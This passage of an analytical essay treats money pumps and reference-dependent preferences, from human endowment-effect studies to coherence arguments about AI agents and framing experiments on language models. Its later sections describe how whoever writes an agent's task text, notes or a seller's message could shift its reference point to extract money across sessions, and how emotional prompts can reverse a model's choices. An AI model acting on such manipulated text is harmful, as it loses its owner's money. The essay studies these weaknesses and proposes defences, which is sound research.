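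Apart from the card, the groups differed in that the second could also choose a decoy, a lottery clearly worse than A. When 78 other students saw the same three lotteries without receiving a card, 45% chose B, so the card itself seems to have raised B's share from 45% to 61%. A's share fell from 54% to 37%, which is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.059).

Most of the students who kept B don't seem to have done so out of laziness, since only one mentioned convenience. Among those who gave a usable reason, 68% of the students with the card cited the largest prize or a taste for risk, compared with 31% of those who chose between A and B alone.

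Kőszegi and Rabin's model can't explain the reversal in the version Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou use, although they write that it can. That version combines diminishing marginal utility and loss aversion with no diminishing sensitivity to losses, so each further pound adds no more value than the one before, whatever the reference point. B has the same average as A but a wider spread, so a person with these preferences never strictly prefers B, even when B is her reference point. Diminishing sensitivity to losses might explain the reversal, and so might a plain reluctance to swap.

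### Loss aversion or inertia

Gal (2006), in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, argues that this reluctance explains most of the evidence for loss aversion. He says people need a motive to change anything, and their preferences are often too vague to give them one. A person may find any sum between about $3 and $7 neither clearly better nor clearly worse than a mug. She then won't pay more than $3 for a mug or sell hers for less than $7, even if losses feel no larger to her than gains. In the terms of the previous section, she has a preferential gap and follows the rule of inertia.

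Gal asked 110 students to imagine owning a quarter minted in Denver or Philadelphia and to say whether they would swap it for one from the other city. Over 85% kept their own coin. Loss aversion doesn't predict this, since people hardly feel a loss when they exchange a coin for an equivalent one.

Gal also gave 133 students two questions about risk. When he asked how large a prize they would need to accept an even chance of losing $100, the median answer was $500, and fewer than 2% would accept a prize of $100. But when he asked them to divide $100 between a safe return of 3% and an even chance of doubling or losing their stake, 23% put everything on the gamble and another 55% put some on it. He attributes the difference to the lack of a status quo in the second question. However, both questions were hypothetical, and the second let people risk just a few dollars.

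A 1998 study by Gretchen Chapman fits his account well. When she offered people a nickel to trade, most swapped an item for an identical one, but they were less willing to swap it for something different. If they had been exactly indifferent between two different items, a nickel should have been enough to get them to trade those too. But loss aversion can also explain this pattern, because swapping one mug for another leaves a person with as many mugs as before.

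Ericson and Fuster also cite Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler, who found that the endowment effect disappears under certain changes to the experimental procedure. This suggests that misunderstandings may cause some of the effect. Ericson and Fuster still consider loss aversion the leading explanation but think that people may use several reference points at once. Someone who gets a bonus of $9,800 may be pleased because it is more than she expected and more than last year's, yet disappointed because a colleague got more and it falls short of $10,000. Someone trying to exploit her by changing one of these comparisons would leave the other three in place.

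### Experienced traders

In the early 2000s, the economist John List ran similar experiments at markets for sports cards and other collectibles. Ordinary visitors tended to keep whatever he gave them, but experienced dealers swapped about as readily as standard theory predicts. The dealers may have learned to ignore ownership, or people who never get attached to things may be more likely to become dealers. Dealers may also expect to sell whatever they get, like the owner of the bicycle shop, so they don't see a sale as a loss. Ericson and Fuster describe the evidence from outside the laboratory as mixed.

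Munro and Sugden expected market traders to learn to avoid exploitation, which is different from losing the reluctance to trade. In the additive model, a dealer who lost his loss aversion but kept his diminishing sensitivity to losses would become easier to pump.

### Money pumps in supermarket data

In 2011 Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum used supermarket records to measure how much money someone could in principle extract from ordinary shoppers. Lanier, Polisson and Quah give a simple example in *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2026). In the first week, two goods cost $1 and $2, and a shopper buys one unit of the first and two of the second for $5. In the second week the prices swap, and she buys two units of the first and one of the second, again for $5. Each week, the other week's basket would have cost only $4.

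Each week, an arbitrageur could buy the cheaper basket and sell her the one she wants. After two weeks he has bought and sold the same goods and made $2. The money-pump index divides this profit by the shopper's spending, which gives 2/10, or 20%. Her choices also violate the generalised axiom of revealed preference. The axiom counts buying one basket when another was affordable as a preference for the first, and it forbids cycles of such preferences in which at least one rejected basket was strictly cheaper.

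In *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, Kader (2026) reanalysed the data, which cover 494 households' purchases of 375 goods. Of these households, 396 (80%) violated the axiom. Their money pump index averaged about 6%, and the highest was 28%. The index is a share of the money spent on the purchases in a cycle, not of a household's whole grocery bill.

Calculating the exact average is impractical because a household with 25 observations can have over a trillion cycles of length ten alone. Echenique, Lee and Shum therefore looked only at cycles of two, three or four purchases. Kader instead takes random samples that include cycles of every length, and gets an average of 6.07%, close to the 6.10% from the short cycles.

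The index measures inconsistency in purchases from any cause, so a high score is not evidence of a moving reference point. The shopper in the example might have stable tastes but remember last week's prices, and so buy more of whatever was cheap then. Lanier and colleagues show more generally that outdated or misperceived prices can make a shopper with a fixed utility function look like a money pump. Purchases may also look inconsistent because a household has guests, stocks up during a sale, or sends a different person to the shop. The profit is also hypothetical, since nobody made these trades with the households.

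### What the evidence supports

Reference points can move within minutes and people don't fully foresee this, as critics who consider reference-dependent agents exploitable say. But none of these studies led anyone through a cycle of trades, and most people in Knetsch's experiment would have refused the first trade.

The evidence raises a problem for those who would count the change from the reference point as part of the outcome. If giving up a mug really hurts, the description of the outcome should include that hurt. But people who don't yet own the mug underestimate how attached they will become to it, so their choices at that stage don't show how much the outcome will matter to them.

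Luce's additive theory avoids the trade pump only if losing a thing exactly cancels getting it, which Luce doubted. If the two did cancel, buying and selling prices should be about equal, but in the mug experiments they weren't. These experiments provide little evidence about his main claim, which concerns how gambles are laid out.

The experiments give the most support to the idea that such agents can protect themselves, but only through inertia. People mostly avoid money pumps by keeping what they have, and the studies of foresight give little reason to think that they avoid them by planning ahead.

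These results don't establish whether the mug owners were rational. Most of them kept their mugs, but a common choice can still be a mistake. Losing money wouldn't prove a mistake either, if the owner knew the price and thought keeping the mug was worth it. To judge the owners' rationality, we would need to know whether people stand by their choices once they understand how ownership affects them, which these experiments didn't test.

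## Whether the argument applies to AI agents

Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue about what rationality requires. Some writers on AI safety use them to predict what advanced AI systems will do. The philosopher Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines a version of the prediction that runs roughly as follows:

- An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can be led into dominated choices, meaning that some other available strategy would have left it better off in one respect and worse off in none.
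- Capable AI agents will avoid dominated choices.
- Capable AI agents will therefore behave as if they maximise expected utility.

The prediction is only about behaviour, so a system could act as predicted without calculating any utilities. Bales adds that the conclusion is of little use unless it helps us predict what such systems will do.

### Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's reasons

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) gave an early version of the argument. He describes several "drives", tendencies he expects in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless someone deliberately counteracts them. He argues that a system able to improve itself will clarify its goals, express them as a utility function, try to act as a rational economic agent, and then usually protect its utility function from modification. His best-known illustration is a traveller who prefers Berkeley to San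 Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time on taxi rides between them.

A reference-dependent agent that could rewrite itself might well do what Omohundro expects. If it foresaw that its reference point would move after each trade, it could freeze the reference point at its present level. Neither the trade pump nor the redescription pump would then work on it. Oddly, though, it would be loss averse forever around whatever it happened to own when it rewrote itself.

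In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) starts with an example of wasted resources. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange because she bought two oranges at 4 apples each and sold them for 2 and 3. Yudkowsky argues that if no consistent set of exchange rates fits a person's trades, the person could have rearranged the trades to get more of one fruit without giving up any of another. He thinks that many results of this kind point to expected utility, and that no rival theory has comparable support.

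Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. But people may be unable to spot the mistakes a much more capable machine still makes, so it could look coherent to them.

Yudkowsky also considers someone who defends Allais's choices by saying that they value the feeling of certainty. He agrees that such feelings matter if one cares about people's happiness, but doubts that a minute of comfort should decide a choice about millions of dollars or human lives. One could give the same reply to someone who appeals to feelings of gain and loss. The reply is even stronger when an AI agent manages someone else's money, because the owner receives the final balance but doesn't share any relief the agent feels at avoiding a loss.

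### Whether a theorem supports the claim about dominated choices

Thornley objects that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated choices. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Bolker and Jeffrey are representation theorems, which don't refer to dominated choices. Dutch book arguments show that incoherent degrees of belief expose an agent to sure losses, but they don't constrain preferences.

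A more promising candidate is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. It concerns policies, which specify what an agent will do after each possible observation. Roughly, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the possible circumstances. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments might justify that assumption, but they rely on premises that one can reject. Thornley rejects the money pump for completeness because an agent can follow his rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has turned down.

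Yudkowsky replied in the comments that money pumps and Wald's theorem together make a coherence theorem. He argued that an exploiter can charge an agent with cyclic preferences a penny for each trade, and that an agent who can't compare two goods won't object to swapping them in whichever direction completes a cycle. Thornley answered that the money pump for cyclic preferences rules out only cycles, which is less than transitivity requires, and that an agent following his rule would refuse the last swap.

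Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete agent that is incoherent but not dominated. He compared Thornley's argument to pointing at a rock, which avoids domination by having no preferences. Thornley replied that one can treat a rock as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. His example was instead an agent with a single preferential gap. Another commenter thought that such an agent would hardly differ from an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley agreed but added that an agent with many gaps could behave quite differently.

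Bales suspects that the completeness pump works if the aim is to predict behaviour. He objects instead to the argument for continuity. An agent that would pay a penny to avoid any chance of some terrible outcome, however small, violates continuity. But it gets a lower risk in return for the penny, so it does not suffer a guaranteed loss. Bales thinks that a capable AI system might be like this, for example if it assigned infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people.

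Moving reference points cause further trouble for the claim, because whether they lead to dominated choices depends on how a dominated choice is defined. No cycle of trades can pump an agent that counts every loss twice but has no diminishing sensitivity. But like the agent that follows the rule of inertia, it can miss a free improvement. Suppose it holds a mug, and would be equally pleased to gain a mug, a box of chocolates or a dollar. One merchant offers it the chocolates for the mug, and another will give it a mug and 50 cents for the chocolates. The agent can refuse the first trade, because losing the mug counts twice, and so miss the 50 cents.

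The agent refuses the first swap, because the loss counts for more than the gain. Looking ahead doesn't help, because once it held the chocolates it would refuse the second swap for the same reason. So it keeps its mug when it could have had the mug and 50 cents. Nobody has exploited it in Bales's sense, which requires a guaranteed loss. But it has made a dominated choice in Thornley and Yudkowsky's sense, because another available strategy would have left it better off.

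### Who could reset an AI agent's reference point

The redescription pump seemed far-fetched for people because the exploiter has to move the reference point back and forth for the same two options. Moving it would be easier with an AI agent built on a language model, which learns about its situation largely from text, including its operator's instructions, a task description, notes from earlier sessions and whatever it reads while working. If the agent takes its reference point from this text, anyone who can write some of it may be able to move the reference point.

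A task description might set a target of 2,000 or describe anything above 1,000 as a bonus. A saved note might record last month's result as 1,000 or as 2,000. If the agent remembers earlier sessions only through its notes, someone who controls those notes could run the two halves of the pump in separate sessions and leave the first fee out of the notes for the second. They could also try hundreds of wordings on copies of the agent before using the most effective one.

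Bales points out that in real life people seldom take advantage of others through the structure of their preferences. Fraudsters lie, and employers and governments use economic or military power. Similarly, someone who can rewrite an AI agent's instructions has little need for a money pump, because they may be able to instruct the agent to send them money directly.

The reference point matters more when someone can't instruct the agent but can give it text to read. A seller can't instruct a purchasing agent to pay more, but can write that the price has dropped from 2,000 to 1,500. If the agent then treats paying 1,500 as a gain of 500, the seller has moved its reference point without access to its instructions or memory.

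A developer could guard against this by having the agent convert every offer into final balances before it decides. A separate program could also record what the agent has held and turned down, and block any trade that would leave it with less. The record would have to be stored where the other party can't edit it.

### What training punishes

Developers work hard to make AI systems competent, and they tend to keep and improve the systems that perform best. Bales accepts that this makes systems less exploitable, but he doubts that it makes them immune. Companies also face strong competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic choices even if no board member has cyclic preferences. Democracies are a closer parallel to a moving reference point. Each government may rank its options consistently, but three successive governments might prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z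 to X.

Immunity to money pumps has no benefit if nobody would ever run one, and it has drawbacks. Developers could put the same effort into improving a system in other ways, such as its understanding of financial markets. Maximising expected utility exactly is also computationally intractable when the description of the world is detailed enough. A system with cyclic preferences may also prefer not to have a coherent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, while its coherent successor prefers A to C. The successor will pay to swap C for A, even though the original system prefers C.

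Bales therefore defends the weaker claim that development pushes AI systems towards expected-utility maximisation, particularly in situations they are likely to encounter. This suggests that systems developed with current methods will come closest to maximising expected utility in situations that resemble their training.

What AI agents learn in training depends on how training scores them. Take the square-root agent from the redescription pump, which pays one fee to swap its gamble for a sure amount and another to swap back. If training scores it by its average final balance, each swap lowers its score by the whole fee. Training can therefore discourage both swaps even if no exploiter ever gets the agent to make both in the same episode. It would also discourage refusing free money, as the agent with the mug does. But the agent may not apply what it learned to new kinds of goods or wording.

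If people rate the agent's answers instead, the result depends on the raters. Raters who share the preferences of most of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents would reward the agent for reversing its choice when the wording changes from gains to losses.

Training can reward an agent for repeatedly returning to the same state if the score depends on changes. Suppose a warehouse robot gets the square root of the number of boxes it adds to a shelf in each step, and loses the square root of the number it removes. Adding 100 boxes to an empty shelf in four batches of 25 earns 4 × 5 = 20 points, while removing them all at once loses 10. The shelf is empty again and the robot is 10 points ahead, so it learns in training to repeat the cycle.

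With the curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to people's choices, a round trip scores above zero only if the robot adds at least 861 boxes one at a time and then removes them all in a single step. The threshold is the same as in the trade pump, but here the robot needs only one kind of good and a lot of steps. If the score is the number of boxes added minus the number removed, every round trip scores zero, so the robot gains nothing by making one.

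Something similar happened in 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but at first didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

### When outcomes include the changes

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objects that the conclusion of the argument is empty unless someone restricts what counts as an outcome. Take any agent, and let a policy specify the action a that it takes after every possible history h. Now define

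U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent maximises this utility function whatever it does. Shah's example is a robot that constantly twitches, which counts as an expected-utility maximiser although it pursues no goal in any ordinary sense. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

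Bales makes the same point about an agent that pays to swap one fruit for another until it is back to the fruit it started with. The agent violates no axiom if outcomes include the time of each swap.

A reference-dependent AI agent may pay to trade round the three-good cycle. If outcomes include the change from what the agent held before, it already maximises expected utility. The prediction that AI agents will maximise expected utility is then true of this agent, but doesn't rule out the behaviour the argument was meant to exclude. If outcomes are only final holdings, the prediction does rule out the cycle, but whoever makes it has to justify leaving out the changes.

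In a later comment on Shah's objection, Yudkowsky argued that training would eliminate a preference for circular histories, because almost any environment that grades later results will penalise strategies that go in circles. Others answered that the argument then depends on an extra premise, that developers train AI systems to care about results. They found this premise plausible but wanted its defenders to state it and argue for it. The premise matters in the case of the warehouse robot, whose training grades changes and therefore rewards the circle. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah, though her title claims only a force towards such behaviour.

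The argument also has content if we name a limited resource, such as money or energy, and assume that the agent doesn't care how that resource is spent. Shah agrees that coherence theorems then have real implications, and says that his objection is to the abstract argument. Bales likewise wants limits on the utility functions we attribute to AI systems. But we would need to know something about the systems to choose the limits, and we might learn more from that knowledge than from the theorem.

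When an AI agent works for someone else, the owner's interests suggest a limit on how much reference points should affect its choices. A company that gives an agent a budget may care about the final balance, and perhaps about sudden swings along the way. It has no reason to pay extra because the agent measured the same balance from a different number in its prompt. So a developer can ask the agent to ignore differences in that number without settling whether a person may rationally care about gains and losses.

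### Agents with a baseline by design

Developers sometimes give an agent a reference point on purpose. An agent that cares only about its task may break things in its way, so researchers have proposed subtracting a penalty for side effects from its reward. The penalty measures how far the world has moved from some baseline. Krakovna and colleagues, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), separate the choice of baseline from the choice of how to measure the distance. They compare three baselines:

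- Starting state: the world as it was when the agent began.
- Inaction: the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- Stepwise inaction: the world as it would be if the agent did nothing at this step, given everything it has already done.

They tested these in small simulated worlds, two of which involve a conveyor belt. In one, the agent's task is to rescue a vase that is about to fall off the end of the belt and break. In the other, the belt is carrying a meal to a customer, and the agent's task has nothing to do with the meal.

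To see how the baseline matters, suppose the agent earns 10 points for taking the vase off the belt and loses 1 point for the effort of putting it back or taking the customer's meal. These numbers are invented. The agent also loses 5 points if the vase or the meal ends up different from the baseline, in either direction. With stepwise inaction, it loses 5 points whenever an action changes what would otherwise happen to the vase or the meal.

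| Baseline | Rescue the vase and leave it safe | Rescue the vase, then put it back | Let the customer eat | Take the meal away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 10 | 4 | −5 | −1 |
| Inaction | 5 | 9 | 0 | −6 |
| Stepwise inaction | 5 | −1 | 0 | −6 |

The agent saves the vase but takes the customer's meal when its baseline is the starting state, because it counts an eaten meal as a side effect. If the baseline is inaction, it leaves the meal alone, but it collects 10 points for rescuing the vase and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The stepwise baseline avoids both problems here. Doing nothing after the rescue would keep the vase safe, so putting it back counts as a new side effect.

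The stepwise baseline stops the agent from breaking the rescued vase, but it also stops the agent from tidying up after itself. If the agent props a door open to carry something through, the open door is part of the baseline at the next step. Closing it takes effort and counts as a change, so the agent leaves it open.

The result also depends on how the penalty measures distance. If it counted only breakages, the agent with the inaction baseline would get 10 points for leaving the vase safe and 9 for putting it back, so it would leave it safe. Krakovna and colleagues propose a one-sided measure called relative reachability. Let R(s, x) be a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. If b is the baseline state, the penalty in state s is the average, over all states x, of

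max[0, R(b, x) − R(s, x)].

The measure therefore penalizes the agent for making states harder to reach, but neither penalizes nor rewards it for making them easier to reach. This resembles an extreme form of loss aversion that gives no weight to gains.

Turner and colleagues, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), use the stepwise baseline with a different measure. They give the agent a set of extra goals and let Qᵢ(s, a) be how well it could achieve goal i after taking action a in state s. The penalty for a is proportional to the sum, over all the extra goals, of

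|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|.

The penalty applies equally whether the agent becomes more or less able to achieve a goal. Gains count because an agent that gains a lot of power may be dangerous even if it hasn't damaged anything. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a version of this penalty as one of five objectives, which the agent follows in a strict order of priority.

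These baselines don't automatically expose an agent to a money pump. The starting state and inaction baselines don't depend on what the agent does later in the task. The stepwise baseline changes with the agent's actions, but an agent that plans to maximize total reward minus penalties still ranks possible histories consistently. When such an agent puts the vase back, it does so because that scores highest under a badly chosen objective.

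Even so, someone else may be able to exploit the baseline to harm the agent's owner. If the baseline is inaction and the penalty is two-sided, any harm that someone sets in motion before the agent starts work becomes part of the baseline. If a vandal has scheduled some files for deletion, the agent is penalized for saving them.

With the stepwise baseline, the danger is that the agent could make a large change in small steps. Suppose a designer exempts changes of less than one unit per step from the penalty, so that the agent can do ordinary work. Someone could then get it to make a change of nine units in ten steps of 0.9 without penalty. Munro and Sugden's agent had a similar weakness, since it refused a trade but would accept the same change in five smaller ones.

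### A training method modelled on prospect theory

Ethayarajh and colleagues put prospect theory into the training of language models in *KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* (2024). KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. Its training data consist of responses that people have labelled desirable or undesirable. For each response, the method calculates

r = log(probability under the model in training / probability under the original model).

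If the new model is twice as likely to give the response as the original model, r is log 2, or about 0.69. The method compares r with a reference point z, which estimates how far the new model has moved from the original one overall. A desirable response then has the value

λ_D σ(β(r − z)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and β controls how quickly it levels off. For an undesirable response, r and z swap places and a separate weight, λ_U, replaces λ_D. Training tries to increase the total value. As in prospect theory, the value changes less and less as r moves away from the reference point in either direction, and the two weights allow the developer to treat desirable and undesirable responses differently.

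Training a model with KTO doesn't by itself make the model's choices reference-dependent. The gains and losses in KTO's formula are changes in how likely the model is to give a response, not changes in anyone's wealth. Suppose the training data contain Kahneman and Tversky's two problems with a bonus, and the labels mark the sure 1,500 as desirable and the gamble as undesirable in both. KTO then pushes the model towards the sure amount in both problems, which makes its choices more consistent. If the labels instead follow the majority of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents, KTO pushes the model to choose the sure amount in one problem and the gamble in the other. Another training method would push the model the same way if it used the same labels, so researchers have to test the model itself to find out whether its choices depend on a reference point.

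## Reference-dependent choices in language models

Researchers have asked language models many of the classic questions about gains and losses. Most of these studies ask for a single answer about imaginary money or lives, in a fresh conversation. They can show whether wording changes a model's choice, but a money pump also requires the model to pay each time it switches.

### Gain and loss wording

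*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) uses four scenarios modeled on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Each puts something at risk, such as 600 people or 600 hectares of forest. A safe option saves a third for certain, and a risky option saves either everything or nothing. Each scenario is worded once in terms of gains and once in terms of losses, so the topic can't explain a difference in choices between the two wordings.

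Six models, all from 2024 or 2025, made 11,519 choices: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick. They had to answer without reasoning first. When they saw only the scenario, every model chose the safe option less often under loss wording than under gain wording. GPT-4.1 chose it every time under gain wording and 38% of the time under loss wording, a gap of 62 percentage points. The gaps ranged from 27 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. Each figure is based on 240 choices.

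Among 198 students, the gap was 19 points when they decided after reading little or nothing more about the options. The comparison is loose because the students always answered the gain questions first and saw each topic in only one wording.

If a model is given the two wordings in separate conversations, it will sometimes take the safe option under gain wording and the gamble under loss wording, as the redescription pump requires. The share of conversation pairs in which this happens is at least as large as the gap, so it is at least 79% for Llama 4 Maverick. But nobody charged the models for switching, and a model that shows a preference in a forced choice may not be willing to pay a fee to act on it.

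Chandramouli and Gernand also let the models read up to four short cards about the options before choosing. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, so they may have pushed models towards the safe option under both wordings without making them less sensitive to the wording.

Reasoning seems to matter more. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with each other and with people. The order of the options and their wording as gains or losses affected the choices of conversational models, but not those of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Comparisons between pairs of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is a key factor in this difference. Chandramouli and Gernand switched off Gemini's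 thinking step, so the gaps they found may not carry over to an agent that reasons before it buys.

### Loss aversion and ownership

The curvature of the value function alone can produce framing effects of this kind, as it can produce the redescription pump. A model can therefore show a large framing effect without loss aversion.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) measured loss aversion in nine models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model simulated 30 participants, who chose between sure amounts and 50/50 gambles, with gains and losses of £0.20 to £12. Estimates of λ, the weight of losses relative to gains, ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. The median was 2.25 among the students Tversky and Kahneman tested, and a recent meta-analysis of human studies gives about 1.96.

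Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher average payoff and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. The redescription pump can't work on a model that always chooses the option with the higher average payoff, because every fee lowers that average. These rates combine large and small differences in payoff, though, so a model might still pay a few pence to switch.

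Weak loss aversion would not protect an agent from the trade cycle. For Kimi K2.5, Marks and Vollberg's more detailed estimates of λ range from 1.07 to 1.28, depending on how they presented the choices. With the exponent of 0.88 estimated for people, the cycle would need only three goods at 1.07 and nine at 1.28, compared with 862 at people's λ of 2.25. These numbers are only illustrative, because the exponent comes from people and λ comes from gambles, not swaps. If the model values each further unit equally, there is no such cycle. Even then, an agent with λ below 1 could be exploited, because it would pay to swap two equally good things in either direction.

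The prices that models state suggest a similar weakness. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model with its reasoning switched on, for buying and selling prices for the same objects. On average it asked less to sell an object than it would pay to buy one, the reverse of what people do with mugs. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. Tak and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness leads models to quote fair prices instead of self-serving ones. A dealer could sell such an agent a mug, buy it back for less and keep the difference, but the prices were hypothetical, so it isn't clear that the model would trade at them.

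In gambles, the same model showed little loss aversion and mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff. But when the prompt induced fear, it rejected every gamble that could bring either a gain or a loss. When the prompt induced anger, it became more willing to gamble, even when the average payoff was lower than the sure amount. Someone who can write part of an agent's prompt may therefore be able to reverse its choices without changing its reference point.

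### Estimates that change with the wording

An estimate of λ is useful only if prospect theory describes the model's choices and the estimate changes little with the wording. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested both requirements on seven models in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*. They used 35 pairs of lotteries and repeated each pair 256 times per condition. The estimates of λ ranged from 0.01 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to 4.0 for GPT-5-Mini, compared with 2.63 in an earlier study of people. For two of the seven models, the theory fitted the choices too poorly for its parameters to mean much.

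Wang and colleagues then replaced the numerical probabilities with phrases such as "highly likely", after estimating from each model's choices what probability it attached to each phrase. For most models, the curvature of the value function stayed fairly stable, but λ and the probability weights shifted substantially. The estimates were steadier for larger models. The phrases only approximated the original numbers, which could account for some of the change. The result describes quick answers, mostly from older models, because Wang and colleagues either disabled reasoning or told the models not to calculate average payoffs, and five of the seven models were open models from 2024.

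Marks and Vollberg found a similar instability when they asked models how good or bad an outcome would feel. When a model rated each amount in a separate prompt, it rated large amounts only a little more strongly than small ones, and eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses. When two of the models rated all the amounts together, their ratings became almost proportional to the money. So the same model can appear to have a sharply curved value function or a straight one, depending on how the amounts are presented. The ratings also didn't reliably explain a model's choices any better than the amounts of money did.

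*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) instead uses the scores that models assign to each possible answer. The models' choices were coherent about economic content but also changed with features of the menu that had no economic meaning.

### Whether larger models have a single ranking

The best-known evidence that larger models are more coherent comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other. They then gave each outcome a utility with an average and a spread, chosen to best fit these probabilities.

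The fitted utilities predicted more of the choices in larger models, and the chance of a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest. The utility of a lottery was also closer to the expected utility of its outcomes in larger models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fit. However, the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behavior in further experiments.

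Critics object that the method forces a choice. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested preferences between the same countries that Mazeika and colleagues used, and got very different results when the models could give a neutral answer. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), which covers 24 models, between 48% and 100% of a model's answers about its stated preferences were neutral when the format allowed it. A defender can reply that people who are indifferent also have to pick something, and that a model which always picks the first option comes out as indifferent once both orders are averaged. This reply works if the model is truly indifferent, but the model might instead have preferential gaps, which can't be distinguished from indifference when a choice is forced.

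In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) question whether a language model's choices follow a single ranking. Seven open models compared every pair of 50 items in four tasks, such as choosing the funnier joke or deciding whom a runaway car should hit. Suppose a model has one ranking plus random noise that is equally large for every item. If it chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it should choose A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The models broke this rule more than chance could explain, even when the wording and the order stayed the same. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than a single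 one.

This conflicts less with *Utility Engineering* than it seems to. A model can break the rule without a cycle, for instance by choosing A over B 60% of the time, B over C 95% and A over C 80%. Mazeika and colleagues' method can fit those figures with one ranking because it lets some outcomes have noisier utilities than others, but it can't fit a cycle like GPT-OSS 20B's.

A low rate of cycles in such tests is very weak evidence that a reference-dependent agent can't be money-pumped. The agent in the three-good cycle only cycles because its holdings change, and in these tests the model holds nothing. Averaging over presentations also hides the variation that the redescription pump uses, since an exploiter deals with one answer at a time.

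Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for different items, and what payment would make the person indifferent to exchanging one for another. If the answers come from one utility function, that payment should equal the difference between what the person would pay for each. No single function could reproduce the models' answers. The models were guessing another person's preferences, but an agent that shops for a customer has to act on such guesses.

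### Goldstein's argument

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that language-model agents are open to money pumps because of how they produce text. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, then outputs the most probable word or draws one at random. Suppose its answers about three actions reflect uncertainty over four rankings, each listed from best to worst:

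- A, B, C: probability 0.4
- B, C, A: probability 0.2
- C, A, B: probability 0.2
- C, B, A: probability 0.2

The rankings that put A above B have a total probability of 0.6, as do those that put B above C and those that put C above A. A model that always gives the most probable answer will therefore choose A over B, B over C and C over A, although each of the four rankings is transitive. If it will pay a small price for each choice, it is certain to lose money. Chawla and colleagues propose the same mechanism for the cycles they observed.

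A trader can money-pump a model that draws its answers at random even if its preferences aren't cyclic. If the model picks A over B 60% of the time, a trader who repeats the offers in fresh conversations will eventually get it to pay to swap B for A and then pay to swap back.

Goldstein attributes the problem to the architecture, but his cycle also depends on how the model's probability is spread across rankings. If one ranking has more than half of the probability, a model that always gives the most probable answer follows that ranking and never cycles. Chawla and colleagues' estimates of this spread vary widely. One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices about the runaway car, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's needed about five. A model that reasons before answering may also settle on one ranking as it reasons.

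Goldstein makes an exception for a single running conversation, where the model can see its earlier answers and keep later ones consistent with them, much as a resolute chooser sticks to a plan. An agent is most vulnerable to money pumps when it meets each offer in a separate session. Goldstein thinks this vulnerability could be useful, since people might be able to use money pumps to strip a dangerous AI system of its resources. His argument is theoretical, and he did not try to money-pump a model.

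His cycle doesn't involve gains and losses, so a successful pump wouldn't by itself show that a model has a reference point.

### Four explanations of a framing effect

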